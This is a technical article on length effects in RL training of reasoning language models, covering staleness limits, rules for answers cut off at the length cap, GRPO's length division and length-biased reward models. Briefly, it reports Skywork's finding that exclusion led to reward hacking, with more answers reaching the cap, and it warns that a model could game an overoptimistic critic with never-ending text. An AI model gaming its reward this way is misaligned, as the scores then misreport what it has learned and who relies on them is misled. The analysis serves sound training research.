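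Suppose the model writes 50 tokens per second and the trainer makes an update every two minutes, so an answer grows by 6,000 tokens between updates. The system discards an answer if the trainer makes more than four updates while the model is writing it. It therefore keeps all answers of up to 24,000 tokens and discards all answers above 30,000 tokens, regardless of quality. Between those lengths, the outcome depends on when the answer started relative to an update.

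In the terms of the earlier derivation, s(L) is zero for those lengths, and no reweighting can make up for the missing answers.

The length at which answers are discarded can change even if the limit stays the same. If better hardware halves the time per update, an answer grows by only 3,000 tokens between updates, and a limit of four updates starts to discard answers at 12,000 tokens instead of 24,000. This length also falls if the inference engine generates each answer more slowly because it is handling more of them at once. If the model learns to reason for longer during training, a limit that was harmless at the beginning may start to discard the answers that reflect this progress.

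In APRIL, with a cap of 16,384 tokens, answers needed at most five policy versions, so a limit of five updates would not have removed any. Answers several times as long as the cap could easily exceed that limit.

Checking an answer's age after it finishes, instead of cancelling slow answers, makes it easier to measure what the age limit removes. Each finished answer already has a length and a reward, so a developer can log both and see which lengths are removed and how often those answers were correct.

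Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter coding model that Meta released in 2025, used a very loose limit: its training skipped outputs more than 100 updates behind the current policy. At the speeds in the example, an answer would have to reach 600,000 tokens to exceed that limit, or an agent would have to work for more than three hours. Such a rule mainly removes extreme cases and keeps ordinary long answers. However, the trainer has to cope with much older data, and DORA's slower learning at a limit of three suggests that this can slow training.

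Upstage's Solar Open 2 checks the staleness of individual tokens as well as whole outputs. It masks stale tokens so they don't contribute to the loss, and keeps outputs that are fresh enough to be useful. Training can then skip the oldest part of an answer and still use the rest.

The table shows the difference for the example above, with the same limit of four updates applied to whole answers and to individual tokens. (The numbers are illustrative and are not the settings of either company.)

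| Answer length | Chance that a limit on whole answers keeps it | Average share of tokens that masking keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 tokens | 100% | 100% |
| 27,000 tokens | 50% | 97% |
| 36,000 tokens | 0% | 75% |
| 60,000 tokens | 0% | 45% |

Masking replaces a sharp cut-off with a gradual decline, so a tight limit does much less damage. A rule for admitting whole answers can reintroduce a sharp cut-off at a longer length. For example, requiring at least half of an answer's tokens to be fresh would keep the answer of 36,000 tokens and reject the one of 60,000.

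Even when a long answer stays in the batch, masking mainly affects its beginning, because those tokens are the oldest. The model often commits to an approach there. Suppose its first few hundred tokens set out a plan to check every case of a problem instead of guessing, and the long answer that follows is correct. If the system masks those tokens, the update reinforces the later steps, but the choice of plan gets no more reinforcement than if the system had discarded the answer. Tokens near the end, where the model either stops or checks its work again, are fresh, so they still contribute to the update.

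A milder version of this effect can occur without any explicit limit. Methods such as PPO and GRPO usually clip the update, so a token stops contributing once the current policy's probability for it has moved too far in the direction its advantage favours. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that DORA relies on this clipping to control the errors from stale data. The policy has had more time to change since older tokens were generated, so long answers will probably lose more of their tokens to clipping than short ones. This is hard to notice because the answers still appear in the batch and in any count of lengths. A developer would have to record the share of clipped tokens separately for short and long answers to detect it.

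## What to do with answers cut off at the length cap

A system that waits for every answer still receives some unfinished ones, because generation stops at the length cap. These answers usually have no final result to check. The trainer can count them as failures, exclude them from the update, or apply a graded penalty to answers that come close to the cap. Developers can also raise the cap so that fewer answers reach it.

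The share of answers cut off depends on the cap, the model and the prompts. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of answers reached a cap of 3,072 tokens at the start of training. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), whose model reasons at greater length, about 40% reached a cap of roughly 8,000 tokens. Answers to hard problems are cut off most often because they tend to be longer. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that more than 75% of answers to AIME competition problems exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% for the easier MATH-500.

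### One group under each rule

Suppose a model answers one maths problem eight times with a cap of 20,480 tokens. Three answers are correct, three are wrong and two reach the cap. One of the correct answers has 18,432 tokens, and the other finished answers have fewer than 16,384. A correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The graded penalty rises linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 0.5 at the cap.

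A trainer that excludes cut-off answers can either leave them out of the baseline as well or keep them in it. The table gives each answer's advantage, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| | Count as failure | Exclude from update and baseline | Exclude from update only | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.219 |
| Two shorter correct answers | +0.625 | +0.5 | +0.625 | +0.781 |
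| Correct answer near the cap | +0.625 | +0.5 | +0.625 | +0.531 |
| Three wrong answers | −0.375 | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.219 |
| Two cut-off answers | −0.375 | 0 | 0 | −0.719 |
| Average push towards reaching the cap | −0.094 | 0 | −0.023 | −0.180 |

(The last row repeats the logit calculation from the two-length example, for a policy that reaches the cap a quarter of the time.)

Counting cut-off answers as failures penalises length directly, because it gives them the same advantage as wrong answers even if they contain no mistakes.

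Excluding cut-off answers from both the update and the baseline removes the penalty for rambling. It also raises the baseline for the other answers, so correct ones gain less and wrong ones lose more. If all six finished answers had been correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. Counting the two cut-off answers as failures would instead give the finished answers an advantage of +0.25 and the cut-off ones −0.75.

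*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, excludes cut-off runs from the update but keeps them in the baseline. In the example, the advantages of the finished answers then add up to +0.75 instead of zero, so training still makes finishing more likely. The push against reaching the cap equals the push under the failure rule times the share of answers that reach the cap, which is a quarter here, so the push fades as cut-offs become rarer.

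In this example, the graded penalty favors short answers most strongly. It gives a cut-off answer a lower reward than a wrong answer that finished. It also starts before the cap, so the long correct answer gets a lower reward than the shorter ones.

If all eight answers reach the cap, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them under any of these rules. Only raising the cap helps with problems that always need more tokens than it allows.

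Some RLHF systems that predate today's reasoning models gave a fixed low score to any answer without an end-of-text token, the special token a model uses to end its output. This rule helps because a reward model can score a fragment as if it were a complete answer, and may even score it highly. With checkable answers, the trainer doesn't need a separate rule, because the checking program finds no final answer and gives no reward.

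### DAPO's filter and graded penalty

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the two best-known alternatives, overlong filtering and soft overlong punishment. They argue that the usual penalty can punish sound reasoning just for being long, which may give the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid. Overlong filtering removes the cut-off answers from the loss.

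Their rewards are +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus the graded penalty. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, −0.5 at 18,432 and −1 at the cap of 20,480. A correct answer just below the cap therefore earns about 0, still well above the −1 for a short wrong answer. A cut-off answer without a result earns −2. The example above uses the same penalty, rescaled for rewards of 0 and 1.

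Yu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and added their changes one after another:

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + higher upper limit for clipping | 38 |
| + graded length penalty | 41 |
| + averaging the loss over tokens | 42 |
| + filtering out groups with equal rewards | 50 |

Filtering appears to add six points and the graded penalty three, but these gains depend on the order in which the team added the changes. Filtering came first, when training was least stable, and some of the later changes might have fixed the same problems without it. The table also doesn't show how much the scores would vary across repeated runs.

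The best DAPO run may not have used filtering. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze quotes a note from the veRL documentation that most of the DAPO experiments, including the best one, ran without it. According to the note, this was because filtering overlaps with the graded penalty. As kalomaze points out, the two have different effects, since the penalty gives the model a reason to finish sooner and filtering removes one.

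### What later experiments found

Skywork's report has the most informative comparison. It starts by splitting the expected reward for a prompt into two factors:

expected reward = chance of finishing × accuracy of finished answers

When cut-off answers count as failures, a model can raise its reward by finishing more answers or by getting a larger share of its finished answers right. A hypothetical model that finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right scores 30%. If it learns to finish 90% but gets only 45% of those right, it scores 40.5%, even though its finished answers are less accurate.

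Something similar happened in Skywork's own run. Over the first 100 updates, overall accuracy rose mainly because fewer answers reached the cap, while accuracy among finished answers fell sharply. The model may have been shortening its answers at the expense of accuracy. But some of the drop could also have occurred because answers to hard problems that used to reach the cap were now finishing and being counted in that average.

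Skywork's engineers then compared the failure rule with both versions of exclusion, using a 7-billion-parameter model, groups of 16 and an 8K cap. When they excluded cut-off answers from both the update and the baseline, finished answers became more accurate, but more answers reached the cap and overall accuracy fell. The engineers regard this as a form of reward hacking. Excluding cut-off answers from just the update gave results between those of the failure rule and full exclusion, as expected from the calculation above.

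Skywork also tested the trained models with a 32K-token limit, which cuts off few answers. All three scored about the same on AIME 2024, and the one trained with cut-off answers counted as failures used considerably fewer tokens. If excluding cut-off answers had protected valuable long reasoning, the benefit should have appeared in this test. Skywork's final training method counts cut-off answers as failures.

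Two other comparisons suggest that filtering helps mainly when the cap is low. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter Nvidia model trained on maths with a cap that rose in four stages. *Part I* (2025) tests common training tricks on Qwen3 models.

| Cap | Effect of filtering in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | Effect of filtering in *Part I* |
|---|---|---|
| 8K | Clear gain | Clear gain |
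| 16K | Smaller gain | – |
| 20K | – | Little gain |
| 24K | About equal | – |
| 32K | Loss | – |

The likely reason is that a low cap cuts off different kinds of answers than a high one. About 30% of the Nvidia model's answers exceeded 8K at first, and many of them were presumably sound. With a 20K cap, *Part I* found that cut-off answers were often repetitive or showed no sign of ending, so removing them from the update protects little of value.

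Filtering at the 32K stage didn't prepare the Nvidia model for longer answers either. When tested with a 64K-token cap, the version trained without filtering scored 73.0 on AIME 2024 and the version trained with it scored 72.4, a gap small enough to be noise. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, the version without filtering scored 48.7 and the filtered version scored 45.7.

Several teams found that filtering makes answers longer. Du, Liu and colleagues at Tencent dropped filtering in *UloRL* (2025) because output length increased too rapidly. The graded penalty worked about as well as counting cut-off answers as failures, so they counted them as failures, which is simpler. *VL Norm* (2025) compared the methods on an arithmetic puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. Filtering produced the longest answers and the graded penalty the shortest, and neither improved the results.

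*Part I* reports shorter answers with filtering at the 8K cap. This could happen if the trainer kept the cut-off answers in the baseline. Training would then still push the model towards finishing its answers, most strongly when many of them reach the cap.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tried a compromise for programming problems. Their trainer checks each cut-off answer for loops by comparing its last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. If the two blocks match, it keeps the answer; otherwise, it excludes the answer with a set probability. Even at a probability of 30%, answers grew longer about as fast as with full exclusion. Test scores rose rapidly and then fell with full exclusion, but rose more slowly and reached a higher peak with partial exclusion.

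The evidence on excluding cut-off runs is mixed for agents. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a software-engineering agent whose developers first excluded runs that hit a limit on context, time or turns, as an earlier project, DeepSWE, had advised. Reward fell steadily and training collapsed. When they used a shaped reward instead, training was stable and the agent worked for more turns. The developers suggest that exclusion suited DeepSWE because it started from a less specialised model and used easier tasks.

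Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a coding agent with about a trillion parameters. In small-scale tests, Cursor's engineers saw no benefit from masking cut-off runs, and they didn't mask them when training the final model. They describe earlier results as mixed, citing *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* and a study of software agents by Golubev and colleagues for using masking, and Du and colleagues for the rapid growth in length. They also cite a finding that masking helps on short and medium reasoning tasks but not on very long ones. They credit this to a paper on R1-Zero-like training, but the wording closely matches *Part I*. Cursor doesn't publish its own test results, so its decision is weaker evidence than Skywork's comparison.

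### The argument over exclusion

kalomaze objects to exclusion on principle. A model in use has no filter that removes its overlong answers, so a user who asks a hard question may get one. If such answers vanish from training, the trainer is improving a different distribution of outputs from the one that users see, and the model has no reason to avoid the outputs that vanished. The essay puts it briefly: "Masking does not induce pressure."

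The essay also criticises DAPO's version of filtering for computing the baseline before removing the cut-off answers. Those answers lower the baseline for the others, although the update otherwise ignores them. This description is fair, but the calculation above suggests that DAPO's version does less harm than also removing the cut-off answers from the baseline, because it preserves some pressure to finish.

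kalomaze points to Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's R1, as a possible example of the damage. Open-R1's developers considered filtering essential for stability, but then found that test results got worse while rewards rose. They concluded that their batches were too small. kalomaze suspects that filtering had removed too many hard problems, but admits that he can't prove it because the decline has too many other possible causes.

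However, a cut-off answer may have been on its way to a correct result. Suppose both cut-off answers in the group of eight would have been correct with another 2,000 tokens. The success rate would then have been 0.625, and each of them should have had an advantage of +0.375. The failure rule gives them −0.375, so it discourages reasoning that it should encourage. Excluding the two answers at least avoids discouraging that reasoning.

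Which error is larger depends on k, the share of cut-off answers that would have succeeded. The failure rule scores these answers too low by k on average. Excluding an output has the same effect as giving it the baseline reward b, so the average error from exclusion is the difference between k and b. Exclusion is therefore more accurate when k is greater than b/2. If half of the finished answers are correct, the threshold is 25%. This fits the table of caps, since k is probably high at 8K and close to zero at 32K.

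A developer could estimate k by letting a random sample of cut-off answers continue past the cap and checking the results. This would take some extra computation but would replace much of the guesswork.

The calculation assumes that an answer which needs more tokens is still worth having. If the finished product has the same cap as training, even a promising answer is useless to the user when it is cut off, and counting it as a failure is correct. This makes kalomaze's argument strongest when the two caps match, and weaker when developers use a low cap in training only to save time and allow longer answers later.

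Another solution is to estimate the reward a cut-off answer would still have earned. *Divergent Paths* (2026) notes that classical reinforcement learning methods often do this with a learned critic when they stop a run at a fixed point, because treating a time limit as a real ending introduces bias. Suppose a critic gave one of the two cut-off answers a 90% chance of success and the other, which was stuck in a loop, 10%. The baseline would be 0.5 and their advantages +0.4 and −0.4, so the update would distinguish between them.

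GRPO would need an additional network, a critic, to estimate how cut-off answers would have turned out. The estimates would be least reliable at the cap, where they matter most, because the critic's training data would never include the outcomes of longer answers. If the critic overestimated unfinished answers, the model could learn to write text that the critic always rates highly and that never ends.

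### Raising the cap

A higher cap avoids the choice for every answer that now has room to finish. Du and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with four different caps and counted cut-off answers as failures each time:

| Training cap | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.9 | 50.7 |
| 32K | 73.5 | 52.3 |
| 64K | 79.9 | 58.5 |
| 96K | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| 128K | 82.8 | 60.2 |

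Most of the gain came from doubling the cap to 64K. Du and colleagues attribute the small improvement at 32K to the model already being strong at that length. If each test used the same cap as training, some of the later gains would come from the longer test cap rather than better training.

The drawback is a longer wait for the slowest answers. Du and colleagues shorten the wait with partial rollouts, which split long answers into fixed-length segments. With a 64K cap, using four segments cut the time per step from 1,240 seconds to 601.

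Raising the cap during training is another way to save time. Skywork's engineers compared a constant 16K cap with one that began at 8K and rose to 16K after 540 updates. Both runs reached about 60% on AIME 2024, but the run with the rising cap took about 100 fewer hours over 1,000 updates. In that run, accuracy and answer length began to rise as soon as the cap did.

Some results suggest that a low cap early in training needn't do lasting harm. In Skywork's main 7-billion-parameter maths run, the 8K stage cut the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while AIME accuracy stayed similar when the test allowed 32K. Answer length and accuracy both rose in the later stages. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* found that the early stage helped. Its model scored 56.7 on AIME 2025 after the 16K stage if it had first trained with an 8K cap, and 51.8 if it hadn't.

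Agents can also continue a task beyond a single context. Cursor trains its model to summarise its progress and carry on from the summary, so one run can include several generations. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries. Few runs then reach the maximum length, but the model has to learn which details it can safely leave out of a summary.

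## Loss formulas that divide by answer length

A training system can wait for every answer, cut none of them off, and still push the model towards certain lengths. GRPO's loss gives every answer in a group the same total weight, so a token in a long answer counts for less than a token in a short one. Leaving out clipping, the loss for one prompt is

loss = − (1/G) Σ_i (1/L_i) Σ_t ρ_{i,t} · A_i

Here G is the number of answers in the group, L_i is the number of tokens in answer i, and A_i is that answer's advantage. The index t runs over the answer's tokens, and ρ_{i,t} is the probability of token t under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer.

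The policy gradient contains no factor of 1/L_i. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each token's gradient should be multiplied by the full advantage, whatever the answer's length.

### Two correct answers and two wrong ones

Suppose a group has two correct answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. The correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The table compares GRPO's weights with those from a constant divisor of 1,000, leaving out the shared factor 1/G.

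| Answer | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, constant divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.010 | +0.001 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |

GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length. If two answers to the same question earn the same reward and one is ten times as long, each token of the longer answer gets a tenth of the weight. Training therefore favours short answers among the correct ones, whose tokens are reinforced more strongly, and long answers among the wrong ones, whose tokens are penalised less.

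Whether answers get longer or shorter overall depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose the model can tell partway through an answer whether it is on the right track, and that length itself doesn't affect the result. If a is the success rate, correct answers have an advantage of 1 − a and wrong ones −a (before GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which doesn't change the sign of the result). Correct answers are a share a of the total, so they push towards brevity with a strength proportional to a(1 − a). Wrong answers push towards length with exactly the same strength. But at a success rate of 20%, the lengthening affects four fifths of the answers and the shortening only one fifth. The average length therefore changes in proportion to

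a(1 − a)(1 − 2a)

This is positive below a success rate of 50% and negative above it. (If the model can't predict partway through an answer whether it will be correct, both pushes act on the same choice and cancel.) *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) similarly concludes that, on a hard training set, dividing by length favours longer answers until most of the model's answers are correct.

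The division can also shorten answers from the start of training. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that detects objects in crowded images. At first, its shorter answers were more likely to earn a positive advantage, so GRPO's division by length pushed it towards listing fewer objects. Its developers divided by a constant instead.

### How much of R1-Zero's growth the division explains

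The answers of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero kept getting longer during training, and many people took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the increase might come from GRPO dividing the loss by answer length.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" reports the same division by answer length in five open-source implementations of PPO (in TRL, OpenRLHF, veRL, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero), although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. This mismatch between formula and code existed before GRPO was published. The paper suggests that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every training example fills a context of fixed length, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant.

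Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right") is a corrected version of GRPO that removes both the division by answer length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. In code, the trainer divides by a constant, such as the length cap, instead of by the answer's length.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on maths problems with each method. Answers grew longer under both while rewards were rising quickly. Once the rewards levelled off, GRPO's answers kept growing and Dr. GRPO's largely stopped. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, with similar accuracy, though the paper gives these lengths only in a plot. The same recipe brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 43.3% on AIME 2024, but that run had no GRPO counterpart. The comparison also changes two divisions at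 once, so the whole difference can't be attributed to dividing by length.

Their measurements of DeepSeek's models suggest that the bias explains only part of the growth in R1-Zero's answer length. From the base model to R1-Zero, the average correct answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong answer from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold. If the length division had been the main cause, wrong answers should have grown considerably more than correct ones, although training also changed which questions the model answered correctly.

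*RL in Name Only?* (2025) goes further and attributes the growth in length to length scaling combined with giving every token the same advantage, not to better reasoning. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, agree that wrong answers drive length up but dispute the explanation. They point out that a longer answer has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. These offset each other in the answer's total weight, but Liu, Chen and colleagues' argument is about the weight of each token, which does fall.

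Fatemi and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which training on an answer with a negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that ended it, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. This is correct for that token, but training also lowers the probability of continuing at every earlier token. If length has no bearing on success, these effects cancel on average when all tokens have equal weight, but not with GRPO's weights.

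Fatemi and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four problems that it never solved. Every answer earned −0.5, and answers grew longer as the loss fell. Their PPO loss averages over the tokens of each answer, so a longer wrong answer has a smaller loss. A success rate of zero is an extreme case, and GRPO would get no training signal from it.

Training on wrong answers may lengthen outputs even without the division. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models trained only on answers with positive advantages or only on those with negative ones. When the output limit at test time was lowered to 8K tokens, the negative-only model's score on AIME 2024 fell by 5.3 points and the positive-only model's by 3.8, which suggests that the negative-only model wrote longer answers. Without the length division in training, the scores fell by 4.9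 and 3.7 points, so the gap shrank only from 1.5 points to 1.2.

### Constant divisors and token averaging

DAPO adds up the loss over all the tokens in a group and divides by the number of tokens. Every token in the group then has the same weight, as it does with a constant divisor. But if a trainer averages each group separately, tokens in answers to a prompt with long answers get less weight than those for a prompt with short answers, whereas a constant divisor gives tokens the same weight across groups.

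Weighting tokens equally makes the update noisier. *VL Norm* reports an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model answered one maths problem 128 times. The squared deviation of an answer's gradient from the average grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length. If that proportionality holds, a constant divisor or token averaging would make the update in the four-answer example about 1.7 times as noisy, relative to its size, as GRPO's division would. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but increasing variance.

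VL Norm weights each answer in proportion to 1/L^α, then rescales the weights so that they add up to the same total in every group. The paper calls the result unbiased, but its proof treats lengths as fixed in advance, whereas the model determines an answer's length as it writes. With α = 1, tokens in the 100-token answer still get ten times the weight of those in the 1,000-token one. The method therefore keeps GRPO's preference within the group and corrects only the overall size of the update. This may still be a good tradeoff, since a 3-billion-parameter model scored 84.7% on an arithmetic puzzle with VL Norm, compared with 81.1% with GRPO's division, 80.0% with token averaging and 78.1% with a constant divisor.

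### When wrong answers are longer

Wrong answers are often much longer than correct ones. Fatemi and colleagues found that a small distilled reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens for correct answers on MATH-500 and 11,519 for wrong ones. Under token averaging, this length difference gives wrong answers more total weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this sign-length coupling, because the balance between positive and negative advantages depends on length.

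Suppose a group has two correct answers of 1,000 tokens each and two wrong ones of 3,000 each. GRPO gives each pair half of the total weight, while token averaging gives the wrong pair three quarters. *EviRover* (2026) adds that one very long output can dominate an update. If a group of eight had one answer of 30,000 tokens and seven of 2,000, the long answer would supply 68% of the tokens. By the usual rule of thumb for effective sample size, the group would be about as informative as two equally weighted answers.

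Balanced Aggregation averages the loss over tokens separately for answers with positive and negative advantages, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. In the example, this restores the even split. It also gives equal weight to all tokens in the same set, so, unlike GRPO, it doesn't favour short correct answers over long ones.

Sign-length coupling doesn't bias the average update. The policy gradient weights all tokens equally, even if wrong answers then supply most of the total. With rewards of 0 and 1, giving different weights to tokens in correct and wrong answers is equivalent to changing the baseline, apart from the overall scale. In the example, Balanced Aggregation is equivalent to lowering the baseline from 0.5, the share of answers that are correct, to 0.25, the share of tokens in correct answers. This doesn't change the average direction of the update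 (ignoring clipping and the small size of real groups). If noise grows in proportion to length, 0.25 is the least noisy choice. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) had already proposed averaging over tokens to compute the baseline.

Huang and colleagues' results fit this reading. They trained two Qwen models on two sets of maths problems for 500 steps, with groups of 16 answers. The table gives the models' peak and final average accuracy, in per cent, on six benchmarks.

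| Model and training set | GRPO's division | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

Averaged over the four settings, the peak scores differ by only 0.3 points, but the final scores range from 38.4 for token averaging to 40.2 for Balanced Aggregation. Token averaging seems to make training less stable rather than limit the score the model can reach. Huang and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some of the smaller gaps could be noise.

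They also observe that the loss under token averaging drifts well above zero, and take this as confirmation of the bias. This is weak evidence because the loss moves away from zero whenever wrong answers are longer than correct ones, whether or not this does any harm.

They propose using token averaging for models whose answer lengths vary widely, and GRPO's division by answer length for models with a large gap between correct and wrong answers. The peak scores fit this rule in three of the four settings. On Polaris, however, token averaging had the slightly higher peak with Qwen3-1.7B too, although GRPO's division should have done better under the rule.

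### Length-unbiased sequence optimisation

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces GRPO's separate probability ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer:

s_i = (π(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x))^(1/L_i)

The exponent turns the ratio into a per-token average. It also puts a factor of 1/L_i into the gradient, so GSPO has the same length bias as GRPO.

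Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the preference matters more in GSPO than in GRPO. In GRPO, the pushes from correct and wrong answers are about equally strong, as in the calculation above, so they don't consider the effect very significant. GSPO clips whole answers, and the usual settings clip more answers with negative advantages than with positive ones, so correct answers dominate the update. Among correct answers, dividing by length favours short ones.

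Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the 1/L_i in the gradient. They compared it with GSPO on a 7-billion-parameter base model and a 30-billion-parameter instruction-tuned one:

| Model and method | Average answer length (tokens) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
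| Qwen3-30B, GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6 | 76.3 |

Answers were 1.5 to 1.6 times as long with LUSPO, and accuracy rose on both tests. The comparison doesn't show whether LUSPO beats GRPO with a constant divisor, which would also remove the length preference.

They did include GRPO in a test with a vision-language model. Answers became steadily shorter under GSPO but not under GRPO. Average scores on six benchmarks were 43.6 for GSPO, 44.0 for GRPO and 45.6 for LUSPO, although LUSPO did worse than GSPO on one benchmark, DynaMath. When the team added harder maths problems to the training set, answers grew longer even under GSPO.

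### Where the divisor makes little difference

If all the answers to a prompt have the same length, the three divisors weight them equally. For this reason, *MiGrATe* (2025) predicts no substantial difference between the divisors, but it doesn't test this.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* provides evidence that the effect of GRPO's division by answer length depends on how much answer lengths vary for the same prompt. For a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, the standard deviation of those lengths was 1.10 times the mean. Training with the division was unstable, and wrong answers became much longer than correct ones. For a distilled reasoning model, the ratio was 0.45, and training was stable.

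The type of model may matter for other reasons too. *Part I* found that token averaging worked better than GRPO's division on the base version of Qwen3-8B, but worse on most datasets for the version already trained to follow instructions.

Many of the measured differences in accuracy are small. In VL Norm's maths experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO's division, token averaging and a constant divisor scored 57.3%, 57.8% and 57.6% respectively. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports 80-step training runs with a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, in which Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs and GRPO scored 52.6%. The difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs was larger than their average lead over GRPO. Such short runs would probably miss a bias that builds up slowly. However, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025),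 which draws on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, finds that the choice of averaging mainly affects how efficiently a model learns and hardly changes its final performance.

These results concern accuracy, and methods with similar accuracy can produce answers of different lengths. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment, the main benefit of Dr. GRPO was shorter wrong answers.

### Telling it apart from selection by finishing time

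When answers get shorter during a run, the cause could be the loss formula or a collection rule that drops slow outputs. The two can have nearly the same effect on the update. In the earlier derivation for cancelled outputs, an output of length L counted in proportion to s(L), its chance of not being cancelled. GRPO's division makes it count in proportion to 1/L. On average, this is like keeping every 100-token answer and dropping nine out of ten 1,000-token answers, but still using all the answers to compute the baseline.

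The logs are more informative than the gradient about whether the system is selecting outputs by length. A developer can compare the length distribution of the outputs that entered the loss with that of all the outputs the system started. If the two match, the system isn't selecting by length. This requires letting a random sample of cancelled outputs run to the end.

Logged answer length depends on where in the pipeline the trainer measures it. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tests a method that trains on only the eight shortest of every 16 answers. Early in the run, the logged average was lower than in ordinary training, but only because the code computed it after removing the longer half. Later in the run, answers became longer than in ordinary training.

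Comparing the lengths of correct and wrong answers to the same prompts also helps tell the two causes apart. GRPO's division by answer length should shorten correct answers and lengthen wrong ones, so the average should fall mainly on prompts that the model usually solves. Selection by finishing time removes long answers whether they are correct or not. Faster machines or a later cut-off should weaken this selection but would not affect the division.

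The most decisive test is to restart training twice from the same checkpoint. The first run uses a constant divisor and keeps the original collection rule. The second keeps the original divisor, but the trainer waits for every output. If answers stop getting shorter only in the first run, division by answer length is the likely cause. If they stop getting shorter only in the second, the likely cause is selection by the collection rule.

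If answers keep getting shorter in both, something else may be the cause. In one run with a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, described in the same paper on reasoning length, the trainer generated answers to 512 prompts at a time and made a separate update for every 32 prompts. Answer lengths and validation scores fell, while the token probabilities computed by the inference and training software grew further apart. When the trainer made only one update per generated batch, answers grew longer and scores remained stable.

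## Human preference data and reward models that favour long answers

Cancelling slow outputs and restarting interrupted ones both leave the trainer with too few long outputs. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, training usually favours longer outputs instead, because the longer of two answers tends to be preferred.

### How a preference for longer answers becomes a reward

The standard way to fit a reward model to human comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer the first:

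P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(y₁) − R(y₂))))

If the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model can detect only which answer is longer, the best fit scores the longer answer ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher. A real reward model also uses other features of the text, but length is much easier to detect than accuracy or usefulness.

RLHF maximises this score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π_ref. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, multiplied by a strength β. The best possible policy under this objective is

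π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(R(x, y) / β)

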